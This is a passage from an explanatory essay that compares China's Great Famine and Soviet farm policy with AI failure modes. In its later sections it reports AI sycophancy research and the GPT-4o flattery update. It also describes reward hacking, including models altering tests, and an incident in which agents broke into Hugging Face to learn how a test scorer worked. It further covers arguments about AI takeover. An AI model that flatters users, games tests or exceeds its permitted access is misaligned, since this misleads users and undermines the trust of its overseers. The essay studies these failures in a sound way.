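Other economists have studied why some places lost more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces by their leaders' rank in the party's Central Committee. Some leaders were full members and others were alternates, a lower rank. Alternates had more to gain from impressing Beijing, because promotion to full member brought far more privilege and power, while full members had little chance of reaching the next level, the Politburo.

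Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee delivered about 3 per cent more excess grain, and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people, than provinces led by full members. They conclude that political rank explains 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. Full members also wanted to please Mao, so the comparison measures only the extra harm done by alternate members' stronger ambition, not how many people would have lived if no official's career had depended on grain.

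Kasahara and Li studied the rise in grain exports between 1957 and 1959. Nobody recorded which county's grain went abroad, so they divided each crop's exports among counties in proportion to how much of it each had grown in 1957. For example, if a county of 200,000 people had grown 1 per cent of China's soybeans and soybean exports rose by 400,000 tonnes, they would assign the county 4,000 tonnes of the increase, or 20 kilograms a head. To rule out the influence of poor harvests on exports, they used world prices to predict how much of each crop China would export.

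Counties that grew export crops had higher death rates in 1960. Kasahara and Li estimate that 12 per cent of that year's excess deaths would not have happened if exports had stayed at their 1957 level. They also estimate that there would have been nearly 8 per cent fewer deaths, with no reduction in exports, if the state had excused the hungriest fifth of counties from supplying grain for export and taken more from the rest.

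*Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) gives some of the most direct evidence about targets. From 1958 the central government gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all the targets were unrealistically high. The paper compares counties on either side of the boundaries between target zones. Neighbouring counties have similar soil and weather, so a sudden difference in deaths at the boundary most likely comes from the target.

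One study found that raising the target by one standard deviation, a measure of how much targets typically varied, increased the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand. That is more than the rise in the official national death rate between 1958 and 1960. Higher targets led officials to collect too much grain. The estimate is for counties near a boundary, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

Local officials could soften or worsen all of this. In Pi county, near Chengdu, they raised procurement from 48 million kilograms in 1956 to 135 million in 1959, more than half the harvest, and 175 of every thousand people died in 1960. Neighbouring Guan county raised it from 37 million kilograms in 1957 to 50 million in 1959, and its death rate reached 50 per thousand. Mao had visited both counties in the same week of March 1958. Bramall argues from such contrasts that local officials were decisive. His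 examples are good, but he reaches this conclusion mainly because soil, transport and drought do not explain the differences. Errors in the county records could account for some of those differences.

### Why the shares do not add up

The economists measured different things, so it would be a mistake to add up their results and attribute the remaining deaths to bad agronomy.

| Economists | Result | Comparison |
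|---|---|---|
| Li and Yang | 61% of the fall in grain output | Output with and without diverted resources and excess procurement |
| Meng and colleagues | 32–43% of famine deaths | Quotas that ignored the current harvest and quotas that did not |
| Kung and Chen | 16.83% of the excess death rate | Provinces under alternate and full members of the Central Committee |
| Kasahara and Li | 12% of excess deaths in 1960 | Exports at their 1959 and 1957 levels |
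| Liu and Zhou | 18 more deaths per thousand in 1960 | Counties with higher and lower yield targets |

Li and Yang explain the size of the harvest, whereas the other studies explain deaths. Some of the explanations of deaths overlap because they concern the same grain. For example, several rows of the table cover the case of an ambitious provincial leader who met a high quota partly with rice for export.

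Kasahara and Li estimate that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 46 per cent lower if output in 1959 had matched that of 1957, and 60 per cent lower if the state had taken the same share of the harvest as in 1957. Even within this single study, the two reductions add up to 106 per cent, before counting weather (10 per cent) or exports.

People starve only when several things go wrong together. Suppose villagers need 200 kilograms of grain a head. Their harvest falls from 290 to 230 kilograms while the state's share rises from 60 to 90, leaving them with 140, which is 60 short. With the old harvest they would have had 200 and no shortage, so the harvest "explains" 100 per cent of it. With the old procurement they would have had 170 and half the shortage, so procurement "explains" 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they cannot be added, and neither shows how much the shortage would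 shrink if the other cause had been smaller.

### How much close planting and deep ploughing could have contributed

None of these studies isolates the effect of close planting or deep ploughing. Bramall does not estimate how much of the fall in output dense planting caused, and An and colleagues had no data on planting density or ploughing depth. Official statistics still allow a rough upper limit on the effect of these practices, but the reasoning that follows is not a finding by any of the economists.

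The estimates of An and colleagues may include some of the damage from bad agronomy under other headings. They used participation in communal kitchens as a sign of how radical a province's leaders were, and radical leaders presumably also pushed the planting orders hardest. The kitchens and other radical policies account for 17.5 per cent of the fall in output, and An and colleagues leave another 9 per cent unexplained. If bad agronomy caused all of both, it would be responsible for about a quarter of the fall between 1957 and 1960. Its share could be larger if the provinces with radical leaders also delivered the most grain, because An and colleagues would then have attributed some of the agronomic damage to procurement.

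Yields provide a second check. They rose from 1.32 tonnes per hectare in 1954 to 1.46 in 1957, or about 3 per cent a year. At that pace they would have reached 1.55 in 1959, but they were 1.47. On 116 million hectares, the difference is about 10 million tonnes. If the planting orders caused all of that shortfall and also wasted an extra 100 kilograms of seed per hectare on a quarter of the grain land, or 3 million tonnes, the direct loss to villages in 1959 would be 13 million tonnes.

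Restoring the 1957 harvest would have meant 25 million more tonnes, which, by Kasahara and Li's estimate, would have prevented 46 per cent of the excess deaths in 1960. If deaths fall in proportion to the grain restored, 13 million tonnes would have prevented

46% × 13 / 25 ≈ 24%

of them. The proportion is only approximate, because the first tonnes to reach starving people save the most lives. The ceiling could also be too low, since farms had given up their worst land and yields on the rest should have been higher than the trend. On the other hand, it blames the planting methods for everything that held yields back in 1959, including bad weather and the shortage of workers. If they caused a third of the 13 million tonnes, their share of the deaths would be about 8 per cent. Anything from almost nothing to a quarter fits the evidence, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

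Bad agronomy could also kill indirectly. Deep digging took millions of days of work from other farming, so some of the labour that An and colleagues count as diverted may be an indirect effect of bad agronomy. Close planting also made enormous yields seem possible, which helped officials believe the false reports that led them to cut the area sown and raise deliveries. At the yields farmers could have expected, the 18 million hectares cut from the sown area would have produced about 28 million tonnes in 1959, and the state took another 18 million. The total of 46 million tonnes is more than three times the upper limit for the direct damage. But officials had other motives for those reports, and no estimate here separates the influence of those motives from that of the planting doctrine.

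## AI advisors trained on approval

Chinese officials exaggerated the harvest of 1958 because their superiors rewarded large figures and could not easily check them. Developers create a milder form of this incentive when they train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If people like agreement, this training can produce sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Someone who relies on such a system for advice can end up with false beliefs, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

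### How ratings shape a language model

Developers usually train a model in four steps.

1. They train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents.
2. They train it to imitate good answers to questions, written by people or by existing models.
3. People compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
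4. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

so two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best match what the raters chose. Nothing in the formula records whether an answer is true. Accuracy raises the score only as far as raters notice it and care about it, and agreement with the rater can raise it too.

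In the fourth step, developers normally add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has strength β and the training runs to completion, it multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by

(P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

Suppose users state false beliefs, and the model can either agree convincingly or correct them. Before the fourth step, the model agrees a fifth of the time. β is 0.2, so the exponent is 5. Raters know something about half of the subjects and cannot check claims about the other half. All these figures are invented.

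| Subject | Raters who prefer the agreeable wrong answer | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters can check it | 30% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Raters cannot check it | 60% | 20% | 66% |

Raters chose the true answer in 55 per cent of all comparisons, yet training raised the share of false beliefs that the model agrees with from a fifth to a third. The model now almost never agrees with false beliefs on subjects that raters understood. On other subjects, its modest tendency to agree has become a strong one. A developer who tested the model only on subjects that raters understood would see a great improvement.

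### What raters prefer

Much of the early evidence of sycophancy in AI assistants comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the user replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

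"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, to see whether human ratings could be responsible for sycophancy. An answer that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to be preferred, other things being equal, and this was one of the best predictors of the raters' choices. But truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

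For each of 266 common misconceptions, they then had the reward model for Claude 2 compare a well-written answer that agreed with the user with one that corrected him. It scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but it still lost 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. By the formula above, a rate of 45 per cent would push a model slowly towards the truth, and a rate of 95 per cent would push it hard towards flattery. The effect of training therefore depends a good deal on whether the model can already explain why the user is wrong.

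But ratings may not be the main cause. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning, the fourth step, began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, models that had only learned to imitate good answers already had scores at least 92 per cent as high as after training on preferences. That training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

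Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text matters more than raters' preference for agreement. They may be right, but ratings could still have had an indirect effect, because new models imitate some answers written by existing models that were partly shaped by ratings.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta objected in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreement is often correct. They used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and it matched human judgments about 92 per cent of the time. In Anthropic's data, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time, but in many of those cases the user's claim was valid.

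The raters' task also mattered. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, agreement had a 23.4-point advantage on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in a project that recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. So raters do not always reward flattery, and a developer can influence how much they reward it by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them.

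### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the mistake on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when developers tested them separately. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

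Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while a reward based on users' clicks gives the flattering answer 2 points more. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the click reward 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher (0.8 − 0.4). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, even though the developers have not decided to reward flattery and the main reward still has most of the weight.

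Before release, OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial had the same weakness as the training, since both measured whether people liked the answers.

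Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI weighted its rewards, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is more convincing, because the company had little to gain by inventing it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

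*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of a set of online posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

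Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher and were more likely to say they would use the model again. In another experiment, telling participants that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

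The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving answers rather than the flattering ones. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found weaker effects on opinions. They made four versions of the same OpenAI model by changing only its instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with the model, and in another, 198 people used its feedback to revise emails. The flattering versions did not change people's opinions significantly more often than the accurate version, and the final emails were about equally good. With about 50 people per version, the studies could easily have missed small effects. People may also be harder to sway about public policy than about a quarrel in which they want to be right.

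Before the studies, Naveed and Fain tested how each version answered factual questions when a user kept pressing for a wrong or different answer.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% |

Participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Ratings like these would discourage a company from making its model more accurate but give it little reason to make the model more flattering.

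Hall and Hart found a similar result in an experiment summarised in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026). They asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more, but those who were challenged felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. The popular chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

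Wrong beliefs can also survive when users want to learn. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and more of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct when they used the less sycophantic one.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a sycophantic chatbot can lead a user into a false belief even if she updates her beliefs perfectly rationally. Knowing that chatbots may flatter her may not be enough to protect her. She quickly recognises an extreme flatterer, because its answers follow her own messages so closely, but subtler flattery is harder to notice. China's leaders likewise allowed for exaggeration in 1958, but not nearly enough.

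### Training that reduces sycophancy

The models Yang and colleagues studied became less sycophantic in one way during training and more sycophantic in another. The table compares each finished model with its version after the first step of training, when it had only learned to predict text.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer when challenged | Agreed with the user's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
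| SmolLM3 | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% |

All three finished models were better at defending correct answers in mathematics and medicine, but more likely to echo users' views on politics and philosophy. Nobody had designed this training to remove sycophancy, so the results show only that ordinary training can reduce one kind of sycophancy. The results also show that a developer who reports a single figure can easily choose a flattering one.

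In 2023, Google researchers led by Jerry Wei trained models directly against sycophancy. In each training example, a user stated an opinion about a claim, but the right answer depended only on whether the claim was true. After a short period of training, the models followed users' opinions less often on new questions.

Training a model not to give in to users can also go too far, because a user who objects is sometimes right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user objects every time. If it never changes its answer, it ends with 80 right, and if it always does, it ends with 20. If it changes a tenth of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, it ends with 72 + 10 = 82. A good adviser has to recognise a sound objection. A test that counts only how often a model gives in would give the best score to the model that never changes its answer.

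Instructing a chatbot takes fewer resources than retraining it. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut answers supporting a user's delusions by 73.8 per cent. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal workings. According to Clubic's *« Tu as raison »*, four researchers presented a study in October 2026 in which they found separate internal patterns for flattery, servile agreement and justified agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each while leaving the other two largely unchanged. If this works in other models, developers might be able to remove servile agreement without making a model refuse to admit real mistakes.

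Developers now check models for sycophancy before release. Anthropic included it in the safety assessment published with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, released a few months earlier. The company made this measurement itself, and users cannot tell from a percentage reduction how much sycophancy remains. An 80 per cent cut would leave 10 sycophantic answers in 100 if the original rate was 50, but only 1 if it was 5. The ordinary version in Naveed and Fain's test, a 2026 model from a different company, was still only about 60 per cent accurate under pressure.

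### Comparing a chatbot with the officials of 1958

Prendergast's model of "yes men" fits both cases, but the circumstances are otherwise very different.

| | Chinese officials, 1958 | Language models trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The next level of the party | Paid raters, users and a reward model |
| What earns a reward? | High figures and enthusiasm | Answers that people prefer, including some that merely agree |
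| Does the reporter know the truth? | Village officials often did; provincial leaders knew less | A model sometimes gives the right answer and then drops it, and sometimes has no right answer to give |
| Are there outside checks? | Few, because the state had closed the grain markets and some officials intercepted letters | Many for factual questions, fewer for personal advice |
| What does dissent cost? | A career, freedom or sometimes life | A lower score, after which developers adjust the model |

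Mistakes are far easier to correct without terror. The OpenAI testers who doubted the update could be overruled, but they did not risk being sent to a labour camp. Users complained in public, and the company reversed the update within days of releasing it. The Chinese government took more than a year to change course after Peng Dehuai's letter of July 1959.

Users can also test a chatbot more easily than visitors to a Sputnik field in 1958 could check what they were shown. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed, then claimed the opposite in a new conversation. ChatGPT agreed partly with the first opinion and "broadly" with the second, so its answer shifted a little toward the user's view. One reporter's informal test is weak evidence, but anyone can repeat it in a few minutes.

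Competition helps too, because a user can put the same question to models from several companies. If five advisers are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If all five repeat the answer of a single model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong just as often as the model. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text, and the tendency to endorse users appeared across the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

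The main reason for concern is how many people use one model. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, most of whom would have used the same default personality. If the flattery had led one user in 10,000 to a bad decision, it would have harmed 50,000 people in a week. Personal questions are also the hardest to check, because there is often no reference book to settle the answer. *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend*, in The Indian Express, cites a survey which found that 27 per cent of US adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social matters.

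### Models that follow a political line

A model can also follow the views of its owner or a government. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users found that its chatbot would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in its comparison. The centre belongs to a rival government, which chose the narratives and the models, but anyone can easily reproduce the refusals.

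Private owners have the same power. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing them. In July users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects. xAI said the model did this to align itself with the company when users asked for its opinion, and changed the instructions again. If that explanation is right, Grok copied Musk without being ordered to, just as Chinese county officials in 1958 did not have to be told exactly which harvest figures to report.

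Steering a model in this way can be very easy. Naveed and Fain reduced accuracy under pressure from 59.6 to 8.7 per cent using only written instructions, which users normally cannot see. Developers can also build in values during training. Many now use an AI judge to grade answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the judge's emphasis affects what the model learns. They trained a small model with judges that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges played those values down. They chose values that were likely to have this effect, so the result shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. A government could choose a judge's values for political purposes.

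Asking a model the same question while stating opposite opinions reveals whether it flatters users, but not whether it follows a fixed political line, since such a model would give the same answer both times. To detect a political line, a user has to compare models whose owners disagree. That is easy where people can use models from several countries, and much harder where the state allows only models that follow its rules. Soviet biology students had a similar difficulty after August 1948, when the state removed genetics from their courses.

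## Do these catastrophes show optimization power or incompetence?

Optimization power is the ability to steer the world towards a chosen target, whatever it is. Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that a system with enough of this power will cause a catastrophe if its target is even slightly wrong. Others doubt that capable people, institutions or machines pursue any target single-mindedly. Stalin's and Mao's governments look like evidence for the first view, because they pursued a few goals to extremes and millions of people died, but their harvests also fell, which looks more like incompetence.

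### Why an imperfect target might be dangerous

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence ("x-risk") before criticising it. According to this argument, developers will probably build superhuman systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. The systems' goals will probably differ from what people want, because nobody knows how to specify human values or give a machine an exact goal. Since more resources help with almost any goal, the systems would then take control from humans, quickly or gradually.

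Small errors in a target matter because of Goodhart's law. Once people or systems earn rewards for raising a measure, it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* adds that even a measure that is right on average can mislead, because a search for the highest score tends to find the options that the score overrates.

For example, suppose a ministry chooses a model county by comparing reported grain yields. Real yields average 200 jin per mu, with a standard deviation of 20. Exaggerations average 300 jin, with a standard deviation of 100, and are unrelated to real yields. If the ministry compares ten counties, the highest report will be about 660 jin, and that county's real yield will be about 206. If it compares 1,000 counties, the highest report will rise by about 170 jin to 830, but the chosen county's real yield will rise by only about 7 jin to 213.

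*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies similar reasoning to machine learning, arguing that training always leaves some gap between what a system does and what its developers intended, however well they specify the objective. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell which are harmless and which become serious under strong optimization.

Grace doubts that real systems optimize so strongly. A perfect maximizer would always choose whatever scores highest on one fixed scale, given its beliefs. No physical system can do this because the calculation is too large, so she calls real goal-seekers "pseudo-agents". Some of them, such as thermostats, push towards an outcome without looking for new ways to reach it. She expects companies to prefer systems well short of a maximizer, since a system that would do anything for profit would also cause its owner a lot of trouble.

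Grace also points out that much the same argument would predict that corporations destroy the world. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, but people have mostly kept the damage under control. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers her objections or that a slight change to the argument removes them. Grace thinks humans are close enough to maximizers "to be alarming".

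Grace does not discuss Stalin or Mao, but their governments weaken the reassurance that corporations offer. One possible reason corporations do limited harm is that they consist of people, who can refuse or object. The Soviet and Chinese governments also consisted of people, and some Chinese officials resisted after 1959. A company that treated its workers as these states treated peasants would face courts, newspapers and rival employers, but Stalin and Mao had removed most such restraints.

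### The case for incompetence

If optimization power means getting what one aims for, these governments had little of it. Both wanted larger harvests, and their farming campaigns did not produce them. China's grain output fell by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960. In the Soviet Union, vernalization added almost nothing to yields, and farms either never planted or later lost most of the planned shelterbelts.

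Nobody gained from digging fields to twice the useful depth or from burying seed that would never produce an ear. An official who wanted as much rice as possible and knew how rice grows would presumably have dropped close planting after comparing a few strips of land. China's leaders reversed course at the end of 1960, when they could no longer deny the failure, which suggests that they had not wanted the result.

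On this reading, the danger came from acting on false beliefs, so more power would have made it worse and more knowledge would have prevented it. This is a fair description of the agronomy, but it fits the collection of grain much less well.

### What the governments did well

Both states wanted to collect more grain as well as grow more, and people starved largely because the collection succeeded. The Chinese state took more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the crop was much smaller, and Soviet officials took too much from an adequate Ukrainian harvest in 1932.

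A planner with accurate information might not have stopped this, if all he cared about was deliveries. An and colleagues estimated that grain output varies with the strength of farm workers raised to the power 0.41. Suppose that a normal harvest is 100 units, of which the state takes 25 and villagers keep 75, and that the workers' strength depends on what they kept the year before. The next harvest is then

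100 × (grain kept / 75)^0.41

If the state raises its share to 40 per cent, the figures run as follows.

| Year | Harvest | State takes | Villagers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 91 | 37 | 55 |
| 3 | 88 | 35 | 53 |

Harvests fall every year, but the state collects 112 units over three years instead of 75. Output eventually settles at about 86 units, which still gives the state 34 a year. The example leaves out the workers who die, and the seed and draft animals that starving villagers eat, so the real gain would be smaller and might vanish. But falling output does not prove that the planner has failed. If he gives hunger no weight, he may be deliberately accepting smaller harvests to get more grain for cities, factories and export.

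Both states were also effective at silencing critics. The Great Purge and the Chinese campaigns against rightists removed many of the people who could have told the leaders that their methods were failing, which made both governments worse at running agriculture.

The pressure to produce also created some of the ignorance, because Chinese officials with impossible targets reported that they had met them. The targets therefore explain much of the false information blamed for the famine. They do not explain everything, because wanting more grain does not by itself lead anyone to believe that wheat plants do not compete with each other.

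These governments had a great deal of optimization power for finding people and taking things from them but very little for growing crops, so it is misleading to ask how much they had in total. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from sharing knowledge and working together, and much less from individual intelligence. Mao could make millions of officials act together, but their knowledge no longer reached him.

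### The two questions, case by case

The table puts the questions from the beginning to each case. The answers are judgements, and some could change with better evidence.

| Case | Harm with the same target and true beliefs? | Harm with the same beliefs and a softer target? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernalization, 1931–35 | No; officials who knew the real gain would not have ordered it | Probably little; a few years of trials would have exposed it | Both together |
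| Soviet famine, 1932–33 | Yes; Ukraine had enough food and the state took too much | Far fewer deaths | The target |
| Arrests of scientists, 1936–43 | Many of them, even if leaders had known that Lysenko was wrong | Fewer, if the police had not been hunting for enemies | Mainly the target, in this case political control |
| Ban on genetics, 1948 | Probably not; Stalin thought the theory was true | Probably, even with more time for breeding | The beliefs |
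| Shelterbelts, 1949–53 | Yes, though fewer trees would have died | Much less; most losses would have been on trial plots | Mainly the target, which false hopes of rain had raised |
| Lysenko's crossbred cattle, 1950s–60s | Little; farms would not have bought the bulls | Probably some, because the cows looked so good | The beliefs |
| Close planting and deep ploughing, 1958–60 | Little, if officials had known how crops grow and could say so | Much less, without the contest between counties | Both together |
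| Chinese famine, 1959–61 | Much of it, if leaders had understood only the plants; less, if they had also known the real harvest | Far fewer deaths | Mainly the target, made worse by false reports |

The two famines, which account for nearly all the deaths, appear to have resulted mainly from the goals the states pursued. By the rough estimate given earlier, close planting and deep ploughing caused at most about a quarter of China's excess deaths in 1960. False beliefs about plants did most of their damage by wasting labour and seed.

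Close planting is the hardest case to classify because officials kept ordering intensive methods even after Mao questioned those methods in April 1959. True beliefs help little here unless the people who hold them can also act on them.

### AI systems that exploit their target

Reward hacking is one way an AI model can fail by pursuing the wrong target. As Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, it occurs when a model learns to get its reward by a method its trainers never intended. For example, a model rewarded for every program that passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. It needs no false belief to do this, and understanding how the tests work makes it easier.

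*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report for the research organisation METR on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Village officials in 1958 resembled a reward-hacking model far more than Mao did, because they often knew the real harvest but still reported the figure that earned the reward. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Chinese counties behaved similarly when given impossible yield targets.

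The comparison is weak evidence of what a machine might do for its own reasons, because the officials were afraid and most would probably have reported honestly if it had been safe. But it does suggest that setting a target nobody can reach honestly is a bad way to find out what people or machines can do.

### AI systems that fail like a hot mess

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of one consistent goal. If he is right, the failures of a very intelligent AI would mostly resemble industrial accidents, and it would be unlikely to take over the world in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal.

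Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey. Colleagues listed 60 living things, people, institutions and AI models. Five scientists ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. He called this a pilot study and warned that his raters disagreed widely about coherence.

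Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered other explanations. People may call a thermostat coherent only because it is simple. The list of institutions may also be misleading, because organisations usually become well known by being clever or well organised. A list of famous ones leaves out most that are neither, so the two qualities will seem opposed even if they are unrelated.

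Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on AI models directly. They put the same question to a model many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right sowing density is 300 plants per square metre, an adviser who always says 600 has a bias of 300, no variance and an error-incoherence of 0. An adviser who says 0 half the time and 600 the other half is right on average, so his error-incoherence is 1. Both have a mean squared error of 90,000.

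Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes. They used science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones.

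The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, larger models made less consistent errors, but this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

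Averaging 10 independent answers reduces variance to about a tenth. But as Hägele and colleagues note, this seldom works for actions in the real world, because a harvest, for example, can't be undone and repeated.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, so their experiments provide little evidence about badly specified targets. In such cases, they expect the error in the target to become dominant as models improve. This is the case that concerns people who worry about imperfect targets, so the study mostly doesn't address their main argument.

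*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, also objects to the measure. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error-incoherence is almost 1 although it hardly ever goes wrong. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The post adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. A reply on behalf of the research team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of their claims about AI safety went too far.

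Chinese officials ordered crops to be planted too densely in one county after another, and hardly ever too thinly. By the measure of Hägele and colleagues, the error was therefore nearly all bias, not the inconsistency they call a "hot mess". They associate bias with pursuit of the wrong goal, but here it came largely from a false belief about plants, and their measure cannot distinguish the two causes.

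Errors are more dangerous when everyone makes the same one at once. If 1,000 counties each choose a method independently, with a one-in-ten chance of a ruined crop, about 100 counties fail every year and the others can feed them. If all 1,000 follow one order with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the whole country fails about once in ten years. The average loss is the same, but only the single order causes a national famine. Copies of one AI model that share a false belief would also fail together, while their random errors would mostly occur in different places.

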